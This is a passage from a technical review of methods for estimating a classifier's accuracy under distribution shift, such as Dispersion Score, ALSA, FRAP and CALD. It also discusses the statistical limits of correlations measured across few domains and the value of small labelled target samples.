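P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the two classes, and Δ is a distance between their features. With equal shares, the limit is 25% when Δ is 4 and 12.5% when Δ is 12. This explains why separation helps but not why tightness doesn't, since one of the suggested distances for Δ already accounts for the spread within classes. A likely reason is that heavy corruption removes detail and moves all the images towards the same point. The classes then both tighten and overlap, so tightness can accompany either high or low accuracy.

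The table compares R² on corrupted images with R² on three benchmarks of natural shifts, averaged over three networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | PACS | Office-31 | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion Score | 0.972 | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.853 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.840 | 0.850 | 0.567 | 0.832 |
| ATC | 0.926 | 0.486 | 0.594 | 0.481 |
| Average confidence | 0.916 | 0.437 | 0.494 | 0.769 |
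| Fréchet distance | 0.874 | 0.549 | 0.071 | 0.601 |
| Agreement | 0.785 | 0.488 | 0.006 | 0.071 |

Every method except rotation prediction does worse on all the natural shifts than on the corruptions, but the Dispersion Score declines much less than most. Rotation prediction measures how well the network can identify an image's rotation, and requires a network trained for that extra task. It ranked the datasets slightly better than the Dispersion Score on PACS (a Spearman ρ of 0.907 against 0.883) and on OfficeHome (0.944 against 0.869). These natural benchmarks are small. Office-31 has three domains, so its correlations are probably computed from only six source–target pairs.

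### Raw scores and separate classes

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The conversion loses information, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates accuracy directly from the logits.

Their method places a set of reference points, or anchors, among the logits of labelled source images. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is right:

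P(right) = sigmoid( Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−vⱼ² dⱼ²) )

Here dⱼ is the cosine distance from the image's logits to anchor j, pⱼ is the strength of the anchor's effect and vⱼ controls how quickly that effect fades with distance. The sigmoid turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. For a single anchor with p = 3 and v = 1, a prediction at the anchor has a 95% chance of being right, and one at a distance of 1 has a 75% chance. The method learns the anchors' positions and the values of pⱼ and vⱼ from the source, then averages P(right) over the target images. If all the anchors have almost no effect on an image, the method sets P(right) to 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing.

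The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, show no consistent winner.

| Shift | Dataset | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | CIFAR-10.1 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 1.22 |
| Natural | CIFAR-10.2 | 4.59 | 6.20 | 4.19 |
| Natural | ImageNet-V2 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| Natural | Office-31 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
| Synthetic | CIFAR-10-C | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| Synthetic | CIFAR-100-C | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
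| Synthetic | MNIST-M | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |

ATC predicts accuracy well on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2, which are new collections of the same kind of picture as the source. On Office-31, where the three domains differ much more, its estimates are off by over 40 points. "Natural shift" therefore includes some of the easiest and some of the hardest cases. ALSA is better than ATC on the harder datasets, but worse than both competing methods on the standard corruptions.

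Liu and colleagues also observed that a classifier can need much higher confidence in one class than in another to be equally reliable. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* handles this more simply by giving each predicted class its own threshold or correction. Across three classification tasks, separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points. A combination of several corrected scores had an error of 3.09, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. These averages cover 190 synthetic shifts of CIFAR images and seven natural shifts, in which the test images were skin-lesion collections from other institutions. The paper reports a 43% reduction in error on real-world classification tasks. The researchers chose a different combination of scores for each task and measure, so a new user might not do as well.

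Separate corrections don't make the estimate reliable when the mix of classes changes drastically. When the target contained only the two classes that were rarest in training, they still left an average error of 21.7 points, down from 27.0.

### A second opinion from another model

All the methods so far estimate a classifier's accuracy from its own outputs or those of models trained on the same data. FRAP, the method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, also uses a model with much broader training, such as CLIP. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to roughly match the classifier's level of confidence, then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. An image's score is the sum, over classes, of the classifier's probability times the averaged probability. A threshold chosen on the source,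 as in ATC, converts the scores into an accuracy estimate.

Suppose the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of being a dog and 20% of being a cat. If CLIP gives 90% for dog, the averaged probability of dog is about 85% and the score is 0.71. If CLIP gives 90% for cat, the averaged probability of dog is about 43% and the score drops to 0.46. ATC would treat the image the same way in both cases, because the classifier's own confidence is 0.8 in each.

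The next table averages the published errors over the eight source datasets that have both natural and synthetic targets. The natural shifts include changes in the subtypes that make up a class.

| Method | Natural shifts | Synthetic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.4 | 11.5 |
| Difference of confidences | 15.9 | 12.0 |
| Agreement between networks | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| ATC | 9.5 | 7.9 |
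| COT | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| COT with a threshold | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, a similar model | 7.1 | 7.7 |

CLIP helps most on natural shifts, perhaps because it was trained on so many kinds of pictures. COT remains better on synthetic shifts, where corruption may impair both CLIP and the classifier.

Only part of the improvement comes from CLIP's knowledge. Replacing CLIP with random probabilities raised the average error over all 18 test settings only from 6.53 to 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's 8.45. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an error of 10.32.

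The results also depend on which classifiers the researchers include. ATC's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 14.1 points in this study and 2.3 in Liu and colleagues' study. The FRAP tests include networks saved at different stages of training, which may partly explain the difference.

### Confident and consistent mistakes

Suppose a hospital prints a small marker on the scans of ill patients, and a classifier learns to rely on the marker. At a second hospital, where half the patients are ill, technicians put the same marker on half the scans at random. The classifier is now right only half the time, but its outputs look the same as before. It is just as confident, so average confidence and ATC give high accuracy estimates. It predicts illness in half the patients, so COT and the nuclear norm detect nothing unusual. Its two predicted classes are still as far apart, and a second network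 trained on the same scans makes the same mistakes.

Dis² could detect this failure in principle. A critic that uses signs of the disease would agree with the classifier at the first hospital and disagree on about half the scans at the second. But the critic can do this only if the features it receives still contain those signs. Mishra and Liu obtained the tighter limits in the table above by giving the critic only the classifier's logits, which may not contain them. When the critic used the full features, Dis² never overestimated the accuracy of networks trained without adversarial methods, but its mean error was 28.4 points.

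Deliberate attacks on images produce the same kind of failure. Xie and colleagues fitted their predictors on corrupted images and applied them to images with small pixel changes designed to cause errors. These changes moved images into the wrong predicted class and pushed the predicted classes further apart, so the Dispersion Score rose as accuracy fell. The score had the largest squared error of the five methods they compared, 1.359 against 0.847 to 0.933 for the others. When they grouped the images by true label instead, its error fell to 0.483.

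Comparing a model's predictions with another model's helps if the second model doesn't make the same mistake. CLIP might ignore a hospital's marker, but it may also have learned too little about scans to recognise the disease. Since no method can estimate accuracy without assumptions about the shift, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* recommends checking a small labelled sample from the target whenever the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed. Such a change may not be detectable from the unlabelled images.

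## When a metric is used to forecast a new domain

Researchers measure the correlation between distance and accuracy on domains for which they already have labels. A hospital about to adopt a model needs a forecast for a new domain. Many published correlations come from very few domains.

### How many domains a correlation needs

The sample size is the number of domains, not the number of images. Measuring thousands of images makes each distance more precise, but each domain still contributes only one point. To test whether a Pearson r differs from zero, one calculates

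t = r√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)]

where n is the number of independent domains, and compares t with a standard table. The smallest r that passes a two-sided test at the 5% level, which unrelated quantities pass one time in 20, falls as n grows.

| Independent points | Smallest significant r, either sign | Example of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | Styles in PACS |
| 6 | 0.81 | Datasets in the heart ultrasound study |
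| 15 | 0.51 | Pairs of those datasets |
| 21 | 0.43 | Synthetic dataset variants in the twelve-metric audit |
| 180 | 0.15 | Datasets in CIFAR-10-Warehouse |

Pairs that share a dataset are not independent, so a threshold of 0.51 is too lenient for the 15 ultrasound pairs. If the pairs carry only as much information as six independent points, the threshold is 0.81.

Rank correlations have the same problem. The four PACS styles can be ordered in 24 ways, so an unrelated metric has a 1 in 12 chance of putting them in exactly the right order or its exact reverse. Even a perfect rank correlation across the four styles is therefore not statistically significant at the 5% level.

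Even when a metric passes the test, the strength of the relation is also uncertain. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.585 with performance across the 21 synthetic variants. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.21 to 0.81 if the variants were independent, but they come from only seven families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### A correlation of 0.8 with large errors

Suppose a company has tested its model at five clinics, at distances of 1 to 5 from the training data. The correlation between distance and accuracy is −0.8. The last column of the table shows the accuracy predicted for each clinic by a line fitted to the other four.

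| Distance | Actual accuracy | Line fitted on all five | Line fitted on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% | 73% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 62% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 54% | 45% |

The line fitted on all five clinics has a mean absolute error of 7.2 points. This understates the error to expect at a new clinic, because the line was tested on the same clinics used to fit it. When the company fits the line without the clinic it is predicting, the error rises to 12.9 points. Ignoring distance and predicting the average of the other four clinics gives an error of 15.0 points, so distance improves the forecast only slightly.

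If the company requires accuracy of at least 60%, it makes the wrong decision at both distant clinics. It uses the model at the fourth clinic, where accuracy is 50%, and withholds it from the fifth, where the model would have met the requirement.

Testing more clinics would make the line more reliable but wouldn't remove the scatter around it. At a correlation of 0.8, the errors around the line have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, which is 60% of the standard deviation of the accuracies. If those errors follow a bell curve, about one forecast in four will miss by more than 10 points, however many clinics the company has tested.

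### Shifts that are detectable but harmless

Instead of forecasting accuracy, many monitoring systems raise an alarm when new data differ from the training data, on the assumption that a large difference is dangerous. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 14 shifts, using TabPFN and TabICL, two models for tables of data. Both learned from millions of synthetic tables and predict labels for new rows from labelled example rows, without further training. For images and text, the researchers used other networks to extract features, which they gave to the table models as columns.

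The researchers counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, roughly the largest drop that chance would produce with 1,280 labelled examples from each domain. Seven of the 14 shifts were harmless by this standard. They set each alarm to go off for about 5% of source batches, then recorded how often it went off for batches of 128 target examples. The table gives results for eight of the shifts. CALD is the researchers' own method.

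| Shift | Accuracy (TabPFN) | MMD alarm | Nearest-neighbour alarm | CALD alarm (TabICL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records, men to women | 82.0% → 91.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hospital readmission, emergency to planned | 88.6% → 90.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit default, university to graduate school | 84.7% → 81.9% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Face photographs, hair colour and sex re-paired | 95.2% → 90.8% | 46% | 100% | 3% |
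| Tissue slides, new hospital | 95.3% → 86.4% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 to a repeat collection | 79.5% → 67.0% | 68% | 10% | 99% |
| PACS, photographs to other styles | 99.8% → 72.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest type, low to high ground | 90.4% → 6.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The distance alarms went off for every batch of women's income records, although the model was 9.4 points more accurate on women. Fewer women than men had high incomes in that 1994 census data, so predictions of low income were right more often for women. The nearest-neighbour alarm also made the opposite error, missing 90% of the batches from the repeat of CIFAR-10, on which accuracy fell by more than 12 points.

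Nguyen and colleagues explain the mismatch with an exact formula:

accuracy gap = E[(w − 1) × ℓ]

The average is over source examples. ℓ is 1 if the model gets the example wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and w is how common that kind of example is in the target relative to the source. So only changes in the frequency of examples the model gets wrong affect accuracy.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of source examples. If a shift replaces 10% of the data with kinds of examples the model gets wrong, and the model was right on all the examples removed, accuracy falls to 70%. Replacing 10% that the model gets wrong with kinds it gets right raises accuracy to 90%, although the distance is the same. If the shift replaces 40% of the data, and the model is right on both the old and new kinds of examples, accuracy stays at 80% even though four times as much has changed.

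An ordinary distance counts all of this movement, and without target labels there is no way to tell how much of it involves the model's mistakes. The formula assumes that the source contains every kind of example found in the target.

CALD is meant to track harm more closely. It briefly retrains the model's final layers to stay correct on labelled source examples but, like the critic in Dis², to disagree with the model's original answers on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the source, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled examples stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the error falls, and CALD raises an alarm if it falls low enough.

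CALD gave the best balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones, but with TabICL it still flagged every batch of planned hospital admissions. In a simulation where the inputs shifted harmlessly along the boundary between classes, it mostly ignored a small shift but not larger ones. The published results may also overstate its performance, because the researchers chose a setting for each dataset using batches they knew to be shifted.

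### Text, code and tables

The relation between distance and accuracy also varies outside images. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found that detectors of machine-written text tended to lose more performance on distributions nearer to the one they were trained on. They trained five detectors to separate ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on answers from five other language models. They measured how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's in the features of a language network, and compared that distance with the fall in each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a machine-written answer higher than a human one.

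For one detector, AUC fell by 0.080 on the model with the smallest Fréchet distance from ChatGPT (0.400), but by 0.009 on a model at 0.676. Across all detectors, the six Spearman correlations between distance and the fall in AUC (three distance measures on two sets of questions) were between −0.30 and −0.44, and only one was statistically significant. One of the distance measures is the square of another, so those two always rank the models identically. The tests also treat every combination of detector and model as independent, although each measure takes only five different values, and with five independent points only a perfect ranking would be statistically significant.

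Baidya and colleagues suggest that models close to ChatGPT are more confusing for the detectors. Closeness alone can't explain this, since an answer identical to one of ChatGPT's would get the same score. A more likely explanation is that they measured distance only from ChatGPT's writing and not from human writing. Suppose human writing sits at 0 on some scale and ChatGPT's at 4, and a detector flags everything above 2. A model whose answers centre on 3 is only 1 away from ChatGPT, but the detector will miss many of its answers. A model centred on 8 is 4 away and much easier to catch. The researchers report no distances from human writing that could test this explanation.

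In a study of computer code, accuracy fell as distance from the training data grew, which is the more usual pattern. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, trained a classifier to tell functions with a security flaw from the repaired versions of the same functions. They rescaled the features so that no direction dominated, then measured each test function's cosine distance to the nearest training function. When they sorted 1,690 test functions into ten equal groups by distance, accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest, about what guessing would give.

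This steep decline is a poor guide to any one function, since the Spearman correlation between distance and error across individual functions was only 0.157. Averaging 169 functions at a time removes most of the variation that a user would face when deciding whether to trust a single prediction. However, distance did give some information about accuracy beyond the model's own confidence. When the researchers sorted the predictions of a separate, larger model by distance, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9% as distance increased, while average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

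Distance was also less reliable for comparing kinds of shift. Functions from later years were the farthest from the training data, at 0.705 on average, and the classifier was right on 57.4% of them. Functions from unseen projects were nearer, at about 0.65, but the classifier was right on only 51.7%. Repaired functions from those projects were closer to the average flawed training function than to the average repaired one, and the classifier wrongly flagged more than half of them.

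Ievtushenko and colleagues call high distance necessary but not sufficient for severe failure. Their breakdown by type of flaw gives reason to doubt that it is necessary. The classifier was right on 72.2% of functions with one type of memory error and 54.2% with another, at almost the same average distance (0.546 and 0.566).

The strongest of these correlations comes from tabular data. Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TABMF*, trained networks to turn a labelled table into one vector, so that two random portions of the same table get similar vectors. On nine tasks, such as predicting hypertension or unemployment, they compared the cosine distance between the source and target vectors with the published accuracy gap, averaged over many models. Spearman ρ was 0.933 for one network, 0.917 for another, and 0.733 for a standard set of dataset statistics.

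The correlation is based on only nine tasks, although each contributed up to 8,192 rows from each domain. Some of the tasks are related, since the three with the smallest gaps come from one census survey and two others come from one health survey. The gaps also range widely, from 1.9 to 35.2 points, which makes them easier to rank. More importantly, the vectors include the target's labels, so the result is evidence that distance and harm can be correlated, but the method can't be used to predict harm on unlabelled data.

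The three designs differ enough to explain the opposite signs. The code and table studies measure distance from all the training or source data, whereas in the text study, text that is farther from ChatGPT's may also be farther from human writing. The drops in AUC were also small, at most 0.085 on the main set of questions, and a single AUC was often uncertain by 0.02 to 0.04 either way.

### Testing a metric before relying on it

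A developer should first write down the decision that the metric will inform, such as which of five clinics to test first or whether accuracy at one clinic will exceed 80%. They should also fix the features, the distance formula and the number of images at the same time. Otherwise it is easy to try many versions and keep the best. With twelve independent metrics unrelated to accuracy, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level.

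The test should use kinds of shift that are absent from the fitting data. If the fitting data includes mild blur and the test data includes heavy blur, the test only measures how well the metric works on a familiar kind of shift. Lines fitted on corrupted images had much larger errors on natural ones, and SADGE, the combined score for synthetic images, had a negative correlation in 19% of the tests on families left out of its fitting. When the points are pairs of datasets, leaving out a dataset means removing every pair that includes it. With six datasets, that leaves ten of the 15 pairs for fitting.

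The metric also has to beat simple alternatives on the same held-out domains. One is the model's average accuracy on earlier targets, which was nearly as good as the line in the clinic example. Others are the model's source accuracy and its average confidence on the target. For comparisons between different tasks, the number of classes is another alternative. In experiments by Sorkhei and colleagues, it predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than any distance did.

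The developer should report the forecast's average and largest errors in accuracy points, and count overestimates separately. If the decision depends on a threshold, the most useful figure is how often the forecast falls on the wrong side of it.

### What a small labelled sample can show

The last check is to label some images from the target itself. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives the number of fresh labelled examples needed to estimate a score to within α as on the order of ln(1/δ)/α², where δ is the permitted chance of failure. This holds for any distribution. For accuracy, a standard inequality supplies the constants:

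n = ln(2/δ) / (2α²)

If a developer labels images drawn at random from the target domain, 185 are enough to estimate the model's accuracy there to within 10 percentage points with at least 95% probability (δ = 0.05), and 738 are enough to estimate it to within 5. These numbers don't depend on how the target differs from the source.

The formula covers the worst case, and an ordinary confidence interval is usually narrower. If a model is right on 80 of 100 labelled images, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. The 95% interval is 80% ± 1.96 × 4 points, or about 72% to 88%. The hospital could accept the model on this evidence if it requires 70% accuracy, but not if it requires 85%. Labelling four times as many images would halve the width of the interval.

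A very small labelled sample from the new domain can estimate a model's accuracy about as well as a distance metric can. On the natural and generated datasets in CIFAR-10-Warehouse, accuracy predicted from Fréchet distance was off by 7.4 percentage points on average. Testing the model on randomly chosen labelled images gives the same average error with about 19 images if the true accuracy is 80%, or about 29 if it is 50%. Matching an estimator with an average error of 4 points takes about 64 images at 80% accuracy.

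Labels also reveal failures when a model's outputs look normal, as in the earlier scan marker example. A classifier that is right half the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more of 20 images right.

Smaller drops take more labels to confirm. By the standard Nguyen and colleagues used, 100 labels from each domain can confirm only a drop of more than 17 points, and confirming a 5-point drop takes about 1,200 from each.

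Unlabelled data can make performance estimates from a small labelled sample more accurate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones and the scores of several classifiers. The method estimates how the scores are distributed within each true class, uses this to infer the likely label of each unlabelled example, and calculates accuracy or another measure over all the examples. The errors in its estimates were 5.1 times smaller than those from the labelled examples alone.

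The experiments covered health records, text and molecules, but not images. The method also needs the labelled and unlabelled examples to come from the same distribution, so labels from the old hospital can't replace labels from the new one. For the same reason, a hospital that changes its scanner after the first check needs new labels. A distance alarm can be a reasonable prompt to label a new sample then, since a false alarm wastes only some labelling time.
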